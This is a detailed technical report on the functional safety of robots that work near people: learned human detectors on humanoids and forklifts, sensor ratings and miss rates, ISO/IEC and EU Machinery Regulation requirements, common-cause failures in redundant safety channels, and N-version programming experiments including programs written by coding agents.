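### Human detection on Digit 5

Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes how the safety systems on the company's humanoid robot, Digit, have developed. The third generation at first had only a remote emergency stop. Agility then added an external safety controller, but the robot would fall if it lost contact with the controller. The company later put a safety controller on the robot and added a controlled stop. Even so, every Digit that Agility has deployed works behind physical barriers.

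Agility intends the fifth generation to work without barriers while keeping a safe distance from people, which it calls cooperative safety. IGX Thor will run the function that detects people from on board the robot. This function replaces the fence, so a person it misses is unprotected unless another sensor detects them. Detecting people is also harder in one respect from the robot than from cameras on a wall, because the robot moves and its arms or the box it is carrying may block the view.

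Agility says it has to quantify how well the models work, find the specific causes of their failures, show that the system detects those failures, and manage the remaining risk. It says it also has to monitor the models after deployment to catch unanticipated conditions and drifts in performance. Agility does not say what detection rate would be good enough, and the amount of testing required depends heavily on that number.

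This plan is somewhat circular, because the robot may not work near people until there is evidence from such work. Agility could collect part of that evidence while the barriers are still up by running the detector without giving it any control and checking its output against recordings. But people outside a barrier stand further away and behave differently from people who share an aisle with the robot.

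Much of the platform was still uncertified when NVIDIA announced it. TÜV Rheinland was inspecting IGX Thor, Halos OS and the link to the sensors to see whether they were ready for functional safety certification. TÜV SÜD had inspected the chip and Halos Core, but against ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles. Developers could get the software only through early access. Digit itself had yet to be certified.

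NVIDIA's inspection laboratory will check Digit's safety software, AI components and cybersecurity before an outside body certifies the robot. The US accreditation board ANAB has accredited the laboratory, and several certification bodies recognise its work. But the laboratory is inspecting how a customer uses NVIDIA's own product, so the outside certification matters a good deal.

*AI-SafeHumanRobot* is a project at the German university RPTU with Fraunhofer IESE and three companies. The partners aim for PL d human detection all around a humanoid and a safety computer that an outside body could certify to PL e. They also want to use vision-language-action models to derive safe actions for the situation, which would put the same kind of model as the planner inside the safety system. They plan to develop a certification procedure for such robots.

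### A safety agent on two low-cost processors

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics*, built a much cheaper system around trained perception. Despite the title, the language model works only at the design stage. The researchers prompt it to act as a senior functional safety expert, interpret ISO 13849-1 and extract the quantities for a safety rule, which engineers then verify. Fixed code applies the rule while the robot runs:

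d ≥ v_max × T_stop + 1.5 × d_brake

Here d is the distance to the person, v_max the highest relative speed, T_stop the time from the camera to the safety output, and d_brake the robot's braking distance.

This rule is less cautious than the standard distance formula because it does not count how far the person walks while the robot brakes. In the earlier example, an arm moving at 1.0 m/s needs 0.4 seconds and 0.20 metres to brake, and a person walks towards it at 1.6 m/s. With the longest T_stop that Huang and colleagues measured, 58 milliseconds, their rule requires 0.45 metres, while the standard formula requires 0.99 metres before the allowances for intrusion and position errors. The person walks 0.64 metres while the arm brakes, far more than the 0.10 metres the rule adds as an extra half of the braking distance.

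The hardware consists of two boards, each with a Rockchip RK3588, an inexpensive chip with a built-in accelerator for neural networks. Each board independently analyses the video and produces a safety signal. The boards exchange regular "heartbeat" messages and monitor each other's supply voltage. A person in the nearest zone triggers a category 1 stop, and a person in the next zone makes the robot slow down. If a board takes too long to process an image, it triggers an emergency stop.

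Huang and colleagues timed 10,000 cycles in scenes with one worker in clear view, one worker partly hidden, and several workers. The average time from camera to output was 35 to 40 milliseconds, depending on the scene. The time they call a worst case is only the longest they observed in roughly six minutes of cycles. Slower cycles may well occur, but they should be a nuisance rather than a danger because late results trigger an emergency stop.

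They also introduced faults on purpose:

| Fault | Time to detect it | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Neural accelerator hangs | 2 ms | 0.3 s |
| Supply voltage drops | 38 ms | 40 s |
| Heartbeat stops | 52 ms | 40 s |
| Sensor fails | 2,010 ms | 1.2 s |

The researchers set a two-second delay before the system reacts to a failed sensor, to avoid false alarms. A person can walk 3.2 metres in that time, so protection during the delay depends on the other board receiving a good picture. The same is true during the 40-second restarts, when only one board is operating.

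These results are useful for the electronics, but Huang and colleagues do not report how often the detector missed a person. Two boards running the same detector are likely to miss the same people, however quickly each board detects that the other has crashed.

The system is far from ready for its more ambitious tasks. On a workstation, Huang and colleagues tested how well it recognised abnormal objects and dangerous behaviour. They measured the area under the curve, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The average was 0.68 for objects and 0.75 for behaviour, with a score of 0.45 on one set of object data. They present the system as a path towards PL d with Category 3 and do not claim full certification.

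### How ISO/IEC TR 5469 classifies uses of AI

Until recently, safety engineers had little guidance on using trained perception in safety functions. ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), notes that mature functional safety standards do not deal with AI and that some explicitly forbid it. As a technical report, it provides information but sets no requirements.

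TR 5469 covers three uses of AI. A model can be part of a safety function, as Digit's human detection will be. A conventional safety function can guard equipment that AI controls, as when a safety controller stops an arm run by a learned planner. Engineers can also use AI to design a safety function, as Huang and colleagues did with a language model.

TR 5469 combines two scales to judge the risk of a particular use of AI. One sorts AI technology into classes by whether developers can show that it complies with existing functional safety standards. The other sorts uses by how strongly the AI can affect the system. A model based on well-understood physics may comply with the existing standards. A deep network that finds people in images is harder to justify, because nobody can completely specify what a person looks like.

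For technology that cannot comply directly, TR 5469 describes three stages: gathering data, building the model from it, and running the model. Developers choose the properties the system needs at each stage, then set criteria for them. For a human detector, they might have to show that the data include people who are kneeling or carrying large objects, that the trained model finds such people often enough, and that the running system notices a dirty lens.

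The suggested safeguards include redundancy, diversity between components, and supervision that holds the system within fixed limits. Halos uses supervision and redundancy in some form. ISO/IEC also warns that adding more data on familiar situations can steer a model away from rare but real ones, and that continuous improvement undermines earlier verification because the model's behaviour moves away from what engineers tested. Both warnings apply to a company that plans to improve its detector with data from deployed robots. It would have to test each new version, especially on the rare cases.

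A successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, is meant to add requirements in Part 1, with guidance in Part 2 and examples of application in Part 3. The series keeps the same three uses, and according to BSI, the British standards body, it includes general considerations on how security threats can affect the safety of an AI system. The voting and comment period for the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, and in June NVIDIA still called TS 22440 "upcoming". NVIDIA and Agility both need the specification and are helping to write it, which is common in standards work because firms have much of the expertise.

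### What the EU Machinery Regulation requires

In Europe, legal requirements will arrive sooner, when the European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023) replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Manufacturers may assess most machines themselves, but an outside body must assess the products on a short list. The list includes safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and machines with such systems built in.

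The outside assessment is compulsory even if the manufacturer follows every relevant standard. If a component has already passed on its own, a manufacturer that builds it into a robot does not need a second certification just for including it. A company could therefore have a human detector assessed once and sell it to many robot makers. The rule does not cover a learned planner that performs no safety function.

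Under the design requirements, a machine with self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy must not act beyond its "defined task and movement space", which could affect learned planners too. It must also allow data to be recorded on safety-related decisions made by safety software, and the manufacturer must keep those data for a year. Neither the machine nor its operator may change the limits of a safety function in a way that could be dangerous, even while the machine is learning.

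The regulation also affects muting. It requires protective devices to remain fully effective or give a stop command. If a machine has a mode for working with a protective device disabled, someone normally has to hold down a control while the machine moves, but an automated forklift has nobody to do this. If muting counts as such a mode, the forklift's manufacturer would have to use the alternative the regulation allows, which is to ensure a safe zone through other protective measures. The cameras would then be those measures, so the manufacturer could hardly treat them as a productivity aid.

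### Whether a frozen model counts as self-evolving

Developers usually train a detector and freeze its weights before installing it. The regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour", and its preamble can be read either way on whether a frozen detector has it. The preamble exempts software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and programmed only to carry out certain automated functions. A frozen network cannot learn during operation, but nobody programmed its behaviour in the ordinary sense. The preamble also bases the stricter treatment on such systems' opacity, autonomy, connectivity and dependence on data, and a frozen network is at least opaque and dependent on data.

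Commentators disagree about whether a trained model counts as self-evolving once its parameters no longer change. Cristal Standards (2025) argues that it does, because it acquired its behaviour through training. Gowling WLG, in *UK machinery legislation*, likewise expects compulsory outside certification for any machine that uses machine learning for safety functions. By contrast, Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Control systems in the new regulation* treats machine learning and self-evolving behaviour as separate properties, which suggests that a frozen model could use machine learning without being self-evolving.

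The European Commission has not finished its guidance on AI-supported safety functions. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that in October 2026 the drafts on this subject still lacked full approval from the editorial group for the Commission's guide. The four chapters that the Commission's expert group endorsed on 5 November cover other subjects. Even when finished, the Commission's guide will not be legally binding.

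For devices that detect people, the dispute may matter less than it first seems. These devices are on a second list, whose products need an outside assessment unless the manufacturer has fully applied harmonised standards. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) notes that no harmonised standards on AI exist yet under the regulation. The manufacturer of a frozen detector will therefore probably need an outside assessment under either reading, at least until suitable standards appear.

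The 2026 amendments kept the duty to use an outside body and left the term undefined. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, removes machinery from the direct scope of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems and requires the Commission to write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* reproduces the full wording, which amends three articles of the Machinery Regulation but does not change its lists of products.

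Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* criticises the wait until August 2028 as a "two-year limbo". Manufacturers may rely on AI Act standards in the meantime, but the article rightly objects that standards cannot create protections the law does not guarantee. Moving machinery to another law did not cause the delay, however, because the same amendment postponed the AI Act's own rules for high-risk AI in regulated products to the same date. Workers would lose out if the Commission missed the deadline or wrote weaker requirements.

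### When the model misses someone

The main technical objection to trained perception, which also applied to Rashid's machine-checked monitor, is that a predictable decision step cannot correct a missed detection. If the camera system classifies the loading area as empty while a worker is standing in it, the state machine follows its rules and switches off the forklift's protection. This happens without any part breaking, and ISO/IEC refers readers to a different standard, ISO 21448, for performance limitations of this kind.

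Supporters reply that the system does not depend on a single judgement, because a monitor such as the one in Halos can detect that the images have become unreliable and restore the onboard protection. This should work well against darkness, steam and blocked lenses, which affect much of the picture. It helps less when the picture is clear but the person looks unusual, such as someone in a jacket the colour of the cargo kneeling beside a pallet. The monitor also makes errors. If it is too sensitive, the forklift will rarely work at full speed, and the benefit of muting disappears.

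The model also has many chances to detect a person. At 30 images per second, missing someone in one image delays detection by only 33 milliseconds if the model detects them in the next. If the model had an independent 10% chance of missing a person in each image, it would miss them in five consecutive images only once in 100,000 times. But successive images are nearly identical, so a model that misses a kneeling worker in one image will probably miss the same worker in the next.

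Adding a different kind of sensor is a better answer, but the benefit depends on how the designer combines the results. Suppose two sensors each miss 1% of people, independently of each other. If either can stop the robot, the pair misses one person in 10,000. If the robot stops only when both agree, the pair misses almost 2%, which is worse than one sensor alone. A manager who wants fewer unnecessary stops may still prefer to require agreement.

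If a camera is paired with a laser scanner and either can stop the robot, the robot will again stop for every box. Letting the camera overrule the scanner makes people's safety depend on the camera. The sensor paired with the camera therefore needs its own way to tell people from objects. A thermal camera, for example, responds to body heat, though it may be less reliable near hot machinery or when someone is wearing thick clothing.

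Designers can also limit how much the model can switch off. In the trailer, an all-clear from the cameras could shrink the forklift's protective zone and permit a moderate speed, while the onboard sensors stayed active at close range. The forklift would load more slowly than if those sensors were fully muted, but it might still stop in time for a worker the cameras had missed.

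## Can the safety controller trust its sensors?

The laser scanner at the bin can miss a worker because it is broken, for instance if its laser has burnt out. It can also miss a worker while operating as designed, for instance if the worker leans in above the beam. Engineers have mature methods for dealing with broken sensors, but they find it much harder to show how often a working sensor misses someone, especially once a robot leaves its cell.

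### Broken sensors and diagnostic coverage

Many safety sensors test themselves while they run. Panasonic, for example, builds a second sensor into its SD3-A1 laser scanner to detect dirt on the lens. Diagnostic coverage (DC) is the share of a device's dangerous failures that such tests find:

DC = λ_DD/(λ_DD + λ_DU)

Here λ_DD is the rate of dangerous failures that the tests detect, and λ_DU is the rate of those they miss. When a test finds a failure, the sensor signals a stop, so only undetected failures leave people unprotected.

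A recent example is ADAR One, a 3D ultrasonic sensor from the Norwegian company Sonair that locates objects by their echoes. exida's *EC Type-Examination Certificate* (2026) lists 2,801 detected and 150 undetected dangerous failures per billion hours, so the diagnostic coverage is 2,801/2,951, or 95%. At these rates, one sensor would have a dangerous failure about once in 39 years, and one without its tests detecting it about once in 760 years. Only the undetected failures count toward its PFH of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, which is in the PL d band.

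The IEC 61496 series covers sensors that detect people without contact, and sorts them into types by how reliably they detect their own faults. A Type 2 device can lose its protective function between periodic tests, and Leuze's *Electro-sensitive protective devices* pairs that type with performance level (PL) c. Safety laser scanners are Type 3, and Hokuyo's *The standards for safety LiDAR* lists PL d with Category 3 as the requirement for them. ADAR One is also Type 3 and reaches PL d, but with Category 2, so it relies on its tests instead of a second channel. A designer who needs tolerance of any single fault would have to add another sensor.

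Sonair's data sheet, *ADAR One* (2026), also gives a demand rate of four per hour. If the rating holds only when people enter the protected zone no more than four times an hour, it may not cover a robot in a busy aisle.

### Working sensors that miss people

A performance limitation is a weakness in a sensor that has no fault. Carmakers deal with these weaknesses under ISO 21448, which would apply, for example, to a camera system that cannot pick out a pedestrian against low sun. For machinery, the closest equivalent is IEC TS 62998-1, a technical specification titled *Safety of machinery* (IEC, 2019). Its introduction says that general standards such as IEC 61508 and ISO 13849 give too little guidance on preventing missed detections in certain environmental conditions. The specification therefore limits how often interference from the surroundings may cause the sensor to lose detection,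 and sets minimum probabilities for the sensor's measurements and decisions. A draft full standard, listed in Slovenia as *Varnost strojev* (IEC, 2026), covers the same environmental influences and the combination of several sensors.

The two problems overlap. A self-test can find dirt on a lens even though no part has failed, and NVIDIA's monitor for unfamiliar images extends the same idea to lighting and scenery. As with the forklift's cameras, neither the self-test nor the monitor helps when the picture is clear but the detector misses someone.

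For laser scanners, the IEC 61496 series relies on pass-or-fail tests. The part on these scanners, IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2025), defines detection capability as the ability to detect specified test pieces in a specified zone. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues, 2026) describes the pieces as cylinders and cones in three materials. One is black and reflects only 1.8% of the light, like black corduroy trousers. The others are white and retroreflective, which means the material sends light straight back to the scanner.

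A few such tests can support a strong conclusion because a leg that is thicker or brighter than the black cylinder normally returns more light, so a scanner that always detects the cylinder should detect the leg too. This reasoning doesn't apply to a trained detector, because a bigger or brighter person is not necessarily easier for it to recognise. It may detect a standing man but miss him when he bends down, so its developers need statistical evidence from far more tests.

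### Sensors of the robot's own state

Sensing inside the robot is simpler because it doesn't require recognising anything. A joint encoder measures one angle, and the safety controller can compare that angle with a second encoder's reading or the commanded position. If the coupling between an encoder and its joint slips, the encoder will give a wrong angle, but the comparison should reveal the error.

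Force is harder to measure. An arm usually estimates contact force from torque sensors or motor current, after subtracting the torque it needs for its own weight, movement and payload. An unknown payload therefore distorts the force estimate as well as the speed limit. Even with the correct payload value, the force limit on Universal Robots' UR20 has a tolerance of 25 N, more than the 15 N at which half the Mainz participants felt pain at the jaw muscle.

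The torque at a joint also depends on where the contact is. The joint's sensor gives the same reading, 5 newton-metres, for a push of 10 N half a metre from the joint and a push of 100 N 5 centimetres from it. Readings from other joints may distinguish the two, but the arm can still press hard on a finger caught close to a joint before the estimate rises much.

### Scanners, ultrasound, radar and cameras

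Sensors of the surroundings can trigger a stop before contact. The table compares the main kinds.

| Sensor | Usual rating | What it has to detect | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser scanner | PL d, Category 3 | Test pieces, with a minimum size between 30 and 200 mm depending on the device | People above or below the scanning plane, glass, dust, glare |
| ADAR One | PL d, Category 2 | Legs at least 70 mm thick within 2.5 m, torsos at least 155 mm thick within 3 m | Anything in the way, surfaces that reflect sound elsewhere |
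| Radar | Up to PL d | A person, mainly by movement | People who keep still, reflections from metal |
| Stereo camera without a trained model | Depends on the device | Test pieces | Poor light, surfaces without visible texture |
| Camera with a trained model | Not yet established | People, with no agreed test piece | Unusual clothing or posture, partial views, unfamiliar scenes |

Most safety laser scanners on mobile robots scan a single horizontal plane. In *Sonair ADAR One 3D ultrasonic sensor is now safety-certified* (Wessling, 2026), Sonair's chief executive, Knut Sandven, points out that a plane at leg height misses a person leaning towards the robot or an overhanging shelf. Sandven is selling an alternative, but his point follows from the geometry of a single-plane scan. Integrators compensate for these blind spots with large margins and low speeds.

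Sonair had to adapt the tests because the IEC 61496 series describes detection in optical terms, while ultrasonic detection depends on how well an object reflects sound. It used IEC 62998 to define equivalent acoustic tests, and the results varied with the object's surface. ADAR One can detect a hard cylinder 30 millimetres thick at 3 metres, whereas a leg has to be at least 70 millimetres thick and within 2.5 metres.

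The sensor's range also shrinks towards the sides. Legs count as detectable up to 2.5 metres away within 60 degrees of straight ahead, but only up to 1.5 metres at 80 degrees. With the braking and allowances from the earlier distance example and a total reaction time of 0.15 seconds, of which the sensor needs at least 0.112, a robot could move at about 1.8 m/s towards someone in front of it but only 1.0 m/s towards someone far to the side. That is a usable speed for a warehouse robot. The sensor weighs 200 grams.

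Sandven says that a humanoid must distinguish people from objects and that a certified sensor is "an obvious part of doing that reliably". But Sonair's *Documentation and tools* states that ADAR does not classify objects. A robot that relied on ADAR alone would stop for boxes as well as people, as it would with a laser scanner. Sonair also describes ADAR One as the first ultrasonic sensor to meet these standards. Pepperl+Fuchs' *ultrasonic safety sensor* describes USi-safety, a product for driverless forklifts, so "the first 3D ultrasonic sensor" is probably a fairer description.

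Radar works through dust and smoke, but it separates people from a cluttered background largely by their movement, so someone standing still is harder to detect. Another part of the 62998 series (IEC, 2023) covers the algorithms in such sensors and how nearby objects affect detection.

The IEC 61496 series has a separate part for stereo cameras, which includes a clause on zones with limited detection capability. These cameras calculate distance by matching details between two images, and a blank wall or a dark coat offers few details to match. *SafeGuard ASF* (2026), a study of a humanoid that patrols industrial sites, found in real-world tests that changing light and reflective surfaces interfered with the robot's depth cameras.

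### What a fixed cell makes easy

An engineer who installs a scanner in a fixed cell already knows most of what it will detect. The floor is flat, so the beam stays at leg height. Fences leave only one or two entrances, and anyone who walks in has to cross the beam. The engineer also knows the gripper and the parts, and can keep them out of the protected zone.

In the cell, the scanner can also check that it hasn't been moved. IEC describes reference boundary monitoring, in which the scanner keeps measuring the distance to a fixed object such as a door frame. If someone knocks the scanner out of position, the measured distance changes and the machine stops. A robot that travels through a building can't use this check because its distance to fixed objects changes as it moves.

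The scanner's beam also doesn't stay parallel to the floor when the robot tilts. Suppose the scanner is 20 centimetres above the ground and the robot tilts forward by 5 degrees as it walks or crosses a ramp. The beam hits the floor 2.3 metres ahead, and the robot stops even though nothing is in its way. If the robot tilts backward by the same amount, the beam is 46 centimetres high at a distance of 3 metres and passes over anyone lying on the floor there.

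People can approach a mobile robot from any side, so one or two scanners at known entrances are no longer enough. The robot's body and whatever it carries can also block its sensors. A box 60 centimetres wide, held 40 centimetres in front of a chest-mounted sensor, blocks a 74-degree wedge of its view. Two metres from the sensor, that wedge is 3 metres wide, enough to hide several people. Sensors elsewhere on the body can cover part of the gap, but the arms move through their view too. If the software ignores readings from places where an arm should be, it may also ignore a person's hand beside the arm.

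A general-purpose robot's tools and loads vary too, which affects sensing as well as contact force. The designer of a robot cell can test the scanner with the largest part the arm will ever hold, but a humanoid's designer would have to test it with whatever users might ask the robot to carry, or limit the size of the load.

### Thirty million approaches

Suppose people approach a robot ten times an hour, and the designer accepts at most one dangerous miss in a million hours, the upper limit for PL d. The robot may then miss a person in at most one in ten million approaches. To show this with 95% confidence, the designer needs 30 million independent approaches without a miss, by the earlier rule that n trials without a failure give an upper bound of about 3/n. One miss raises the number to 47 million, and two raise it to 63 million.

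At ten approaches an hour, 30 million approaches take three million robot-hours, the same as in the earlier calculation of running time. A large fleet can accumulate those hours within months. Checking whether the robot detected the person each time is harder, because its log of detected people omits those it missed. Someone has to compare the log with a better sensor or recorded video. If a reviewer needs five seconds per approach, checking all 30 million takes about 42,000 hours, or roughly 25 years of full-time work for one person.

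The approaches are also not independent. If 500 workers account for all 30 million, each approaches the robots 60,000 times, often in the same clothes and along the same aisle. Such a test provides much more evidence about those 500 people than about a visitor with a pushchair.

A designer could reduce the number of approaches needed by using two different sensors, either of which can stop the robot. If their misses were independent, each sensor would need to miss no more than one person in about 3,200, and 9,500 approaches without a miss would be enough to show this for each. This much smaller number depends on that independence, which the 9,500 approaches would not test.

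Most misses may well be harmless because people step aside. The risk graph already takes this into account, so a designer who also used it to justify a higher miss rate would be counting it twice.

Engineers usually calculate a sensor's PFH without counting any of this. ADAR One's figure counts only undetected hardware failures, so it excludes misses by a sensor with no fault. Such a sensor could miss one approach in 10,000, like the detector in the forklift example, without any change in its PFH.

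The exida assessment did cover the objects ADAR One has to detect, and an annex to IEC's laser scanner standard relates measurement accuracy to the probability of detection. These methods establish that a sensor detects defined objects under defined conditions, but they don't measure how often it will miss the people who walk up to a particular robot.

### Measured miss rates and field tests

In published tests, trained detectors miss far more often than once in ten million. In *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking*, Taiwo and Ekechi (2026) ran an off-the-shelf detector on two public videos of pedestrians and placed simulated, stationary robots in the scenes. A robot had to stop whenever someone came within half a metre. The table gives the results for their most accurate way of locating people.

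| | Street scene (Zara01) | Outside a hotel (Hotel) |
|---|---|---|
| Annotated pedestrians the detector found | 43% | 26% |
| Dangerous moments without a stop | 56.7% | 77.5% |
| Whole encounters without a stop | 806 of 1,778 (45%) | 1,764 of 2,470 (71%) |

In the street scene, 33.0 of the 56.7 percentage points came from people the system had no position for, and the rest from people it put in the wrong place. A more cautious stopping rule could not make up for these errors. Taiwo and Ekechi tried a rule that ignores depth and uses only the sideways distance, which is never greater than the true distance. With perfect positions, the rule missed no dangerous moments, although 68% to 94% of its stops were unnecessary. With the real detector, it missed 38.8% of dangerous moments in one scene and 70.6% in the other.

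A purpose-built system would probably do much better than these figures. The footage was shot from above, the people were small in the picture, and nobody had trained the detector for that view. But even if the detector had missed no one in all 2,470 encounters outside the hotel, that would have shown only that its miss rate was below about one in 800.

Memmesheimer and colleagues, including experts from Germany's accident insurers and TÜV SÜD, tested robots that clean public spaces. In a cordoned-off area under Ulm's main station, a sweeping robot with a certified laser scanner passed the standard black-cylinder test and stopped at the edge of a staircase. A litter-picking robot with an uncertified depth camera was tested on an artificial lawn. It detected most of the test pieces, which included dummies of a five-year-old child, but missed a chrome pipe representing the leg of a charcoal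 grill.

The team had to make those test pieces because the existing ones represent adults. Below about 16 centimetres from the floor, the child dummy is less than 70 millimetres thick, which is thinner than the legs in ADAR One's specification. The hiking pole is 20 millimetres thick and the grill leg is 11, both thinner than anything a scanner has to detect under the IEC standard. Yet a robot could make a person fall by pushing against their pole, or scatter hot embers by knocking over the grill.

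Only the litter robot's bumper was part of a safety function, so the team also drove the robot into force-measuring devices at its normal speed of 0.3 m/s. Under remote control the robot moved faster, and the impact force exceeded the acceptable level. The team did no further safety tests when the robots entered normal public operation.

Smaller studies point the same way:

- In *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025), a classifier that looked for people in camera images worked on test data but less well in the orchard. Laser detection of high-visibility vests worked well up to 4 metres, provided nothing hid the reflective strips.
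- *Near-Field Perception for Safety Enhancement of Autonomous Mobile Robots in Manufacturing Environments* (2025) describes a camera that looks for breaks in a projected line of light. It failed to detect objects in fewer than 5% of trials, with the objects about 50 centimetres away under laboratory lighting.
- *Person Detection and Tracking from an Overhead Crane LiDAR* (2026) trains and evaluates detectors on data from a single crane's workspace and reports results by distance. This is a sensible way to find out where a detector works, but the answer applies to that site.

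### Skin that detects contact

A tactile skin avoids many of these problems. It doesn't have to recognise a person, and it still works when a box blocks the camera. It can also detect a light touch close to a joint, where torque sensors are weakest. *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (Robotics & Automation News, 2026) describes Gene.01, an Italian humanoid whose skin detects force, pressure, contact, temperature and nearby objects. Its maker plans the first tests in a working shipyard in early 2027 and expects to launch the robot commercially between 2028 and 2030.

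However, a skin detects contact only after it has begun. In the two-mass model from the force calculations, the force peaks (π/2)√(μ/k) after contact. For the arm with a 5 kg payload, that is 33 milliseconds for a chest and 4 milliseconds for a free hand. ABB's controller can take 24 milliseconds just to process an external stop signal. If the arm then brakes at 2.5 m/s², it slows only from 54 to about 52 centimetres per second before the force on the chest peaks. The skin's softness helps more against a blow than its sensors do. A layer as soft as the chest would halve the combined stiffness and raise the allowable speed by 41%.

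Proximity sensing in the skin gives only a little warning. Suppose it detects a person 10 centimetres away. With the same delay and braking, an arm moving at up to 0.65 m/s could stop before reaching a motionless person. If the person is walking towards the arm at 1.6 m/s, the arm's speed limit drops to 0.09 m/s. A robot that works at normal speed therefore needs sensors that detect people from further away.

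Detecting clamping is a better use for the skin, because the force lasts and the motors may keep increasing it. A skin could detect a hand caught between the robot's arm and its body, where no camera has a view, and trigger a stop before the pressure rises further. But the robot has to move again to free the hand.

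## Do the planner and the safety controller fail independently?

The safety case for a robot with a learned planner rests on two claims about independence. The first is that the safety controller's own two channels do not fail together, and the second is that the controller keeps working when the planner goes wrong. The second claim matters because if the event that misleads the planner also disables the computer that reads the safety sensor, even a reliable sensor gives no protection. Engineers have a formula and a checklist for the two channels, but neither covers the planner.

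### Two channels and the beta factor

A common-cause failure is one event that disables two or more parts that should back each other up, such as an overvoltage that destroys both processors. Engineers usually describe the risk with a single number, beta (β). It is the share of a channel's dangerous failures that come from events that disable the other channel too. If each channel fails dangerously at a rate λ, and a test every T hours finds any hidden failure, then approximately

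PFH ≈ βλ + ((1 − β)λ)² T

The first term is the rate of events that disable both channels at once. The second is the rate of coincidences, in which each channel fails for its own reasons between two tests. The probability that one channel fails this way is (1 − β)λT, and the probability that both do is the square of that. Dividing by T gives a rate per hour.

The table shows the result for channels that each fail dangerously once in a million hours, or about 114 years.

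| β | PFH, tested once a year (T = 8,760 hours) | PFH, tested once a month (T = 730 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.8 × 10⁻⁹ | 7.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 2% | 2.8 × 10⁻⁸ (PL e band) | 2.1 × 10⁻⁸ (PL e band) |
| 10% | 1.07 × 10⁻⁷ (PL d band) | 1.01 × 10⁻⁷ (PL d band) |

With yearly tests and a β of 2%, common causes already account for 70% of the total. A β of 10% moves the function from the PL e band into PL d. Monthly tests don't return it to PL e, because they only shorten the time in which a second, unrelated failure can happen.

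So the result depends heavily on β, which is hard to measure because events that disable both channels of a decent design are rare. The simplified method in ISO 13849-1 fixes β at 2% and the machine's working life at 20 years. ISO/TR 13849-3, a technical report from March 2026, gives formulas that allow other values for both, other test rates, and two unequal channels. A designer who doubts the 2% can now at least calculate the effect of a higher value.

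### The checklist behind the 2%

To use the 2%, a designer has to score at least 65 out of 100 points on a checklist of measures against common-cause failures, which is reproduced in Festo's *Safety engineering guidelines*. Each measure earns either its full score or nothing. Physical separation of the two signal paths earns 15 points. Diversity, such as one programmable and one hardwired channel or components from different manufacturers, earns 20. Protection against overvoltage, overpressure and the like earns 15. The other 50 points are for well-tried components, failure analysis, trained designers, and protection against electromagnetic interference, dirt, heat and vibration.

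This scoring method is crude, since a design with 65 points gets the same 2% as one with 100. A designer can also reach 80 points without any diversity, so two identical channels running identical software can pass. The standard has separate requirements for software, but the 2% does not measure the risk of a programming error that both channels share.

Other methods are more finely graded. O'Reilly's *Appendix 10. Scoring Criteria for BETAPLUS Common Cause Model* gives up to 85 points for putting two programmable channels on separate circuit boards, 90 for separate racks and 95 for separate rooms. On that scale, putting the channels on separate boards provides most of the benefit of distance.

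### Knight and Leveson's experiment

One remedy for shared programming errors, called N-version programming, is to have separate teams write the software for each channel. Its advocates expected the versions to fail independently, so two would be very unlikely to fail on the same input.

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) reports the best-known test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification without consulting each other. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson accepted a program once it had passed 200 random test cases, then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a thoroughly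 tested reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and the average program failed in 0.07% of cases. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same case about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and in two cases eight programs failed together. Students from both universities made the same mistakes, so a common teacher can't explain them. For instance, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers store numbers with limited precision. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people go wrong in the same places.

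Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the programming process was casual, the testing inadequate and the problem too small to allow much diversity. They also cited their own six-version experiment, in which the programmers removed 82 faults before acceptance and only one pair of those faults was identical.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson argue that counting identical faults is the wrong measure, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They also argue that the UCLA team had not tested whether its programs failed independently. UCLA's 64-page specification dictated many of the algorithms, which left less room for diversity than Knight and Leveson's six-page specification. A NASA group that included one of the critics had since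 analysed 20 programs, written by a method close to UCLA's, and had also rejected the assumption that programs fail independently.

The reply is convincing on the statistics. The critics were right that the programmers were students and the programs short, but Knight and Leveson had claimed only that the programs did not fail independently on this problem, not that using several versions is useless. On average, three of their programs voting by majority failed in 0.004% of cases, about 18 times less often than a single program. If failures had been independent, the rate would have been roughly one in a million. A designer with diverse software in two channels can therefore expect a real improvement, but a smaller one than multiplying the two failure rates would suggest.

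If the reliability target is strict enough, the designer can't measure by testing how much the safety controller improves reliability. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that software versions fail independently at very high reliability. Showing that two versions almost never fail together takes as much testing as showing that one version almost never fails.

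### Programs written by coding agents

Coding agents can produce extra versions of a program with little effort. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with the same specification, using five agent systems, 23 underlying models and three programming languages. Of 69 programs, 48 passed the 200-case entry test. On the million cases, two or more of these programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Changing the language or the agent did not remove the overlap. The most common shared mistake was calculating the circle that passes through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them.

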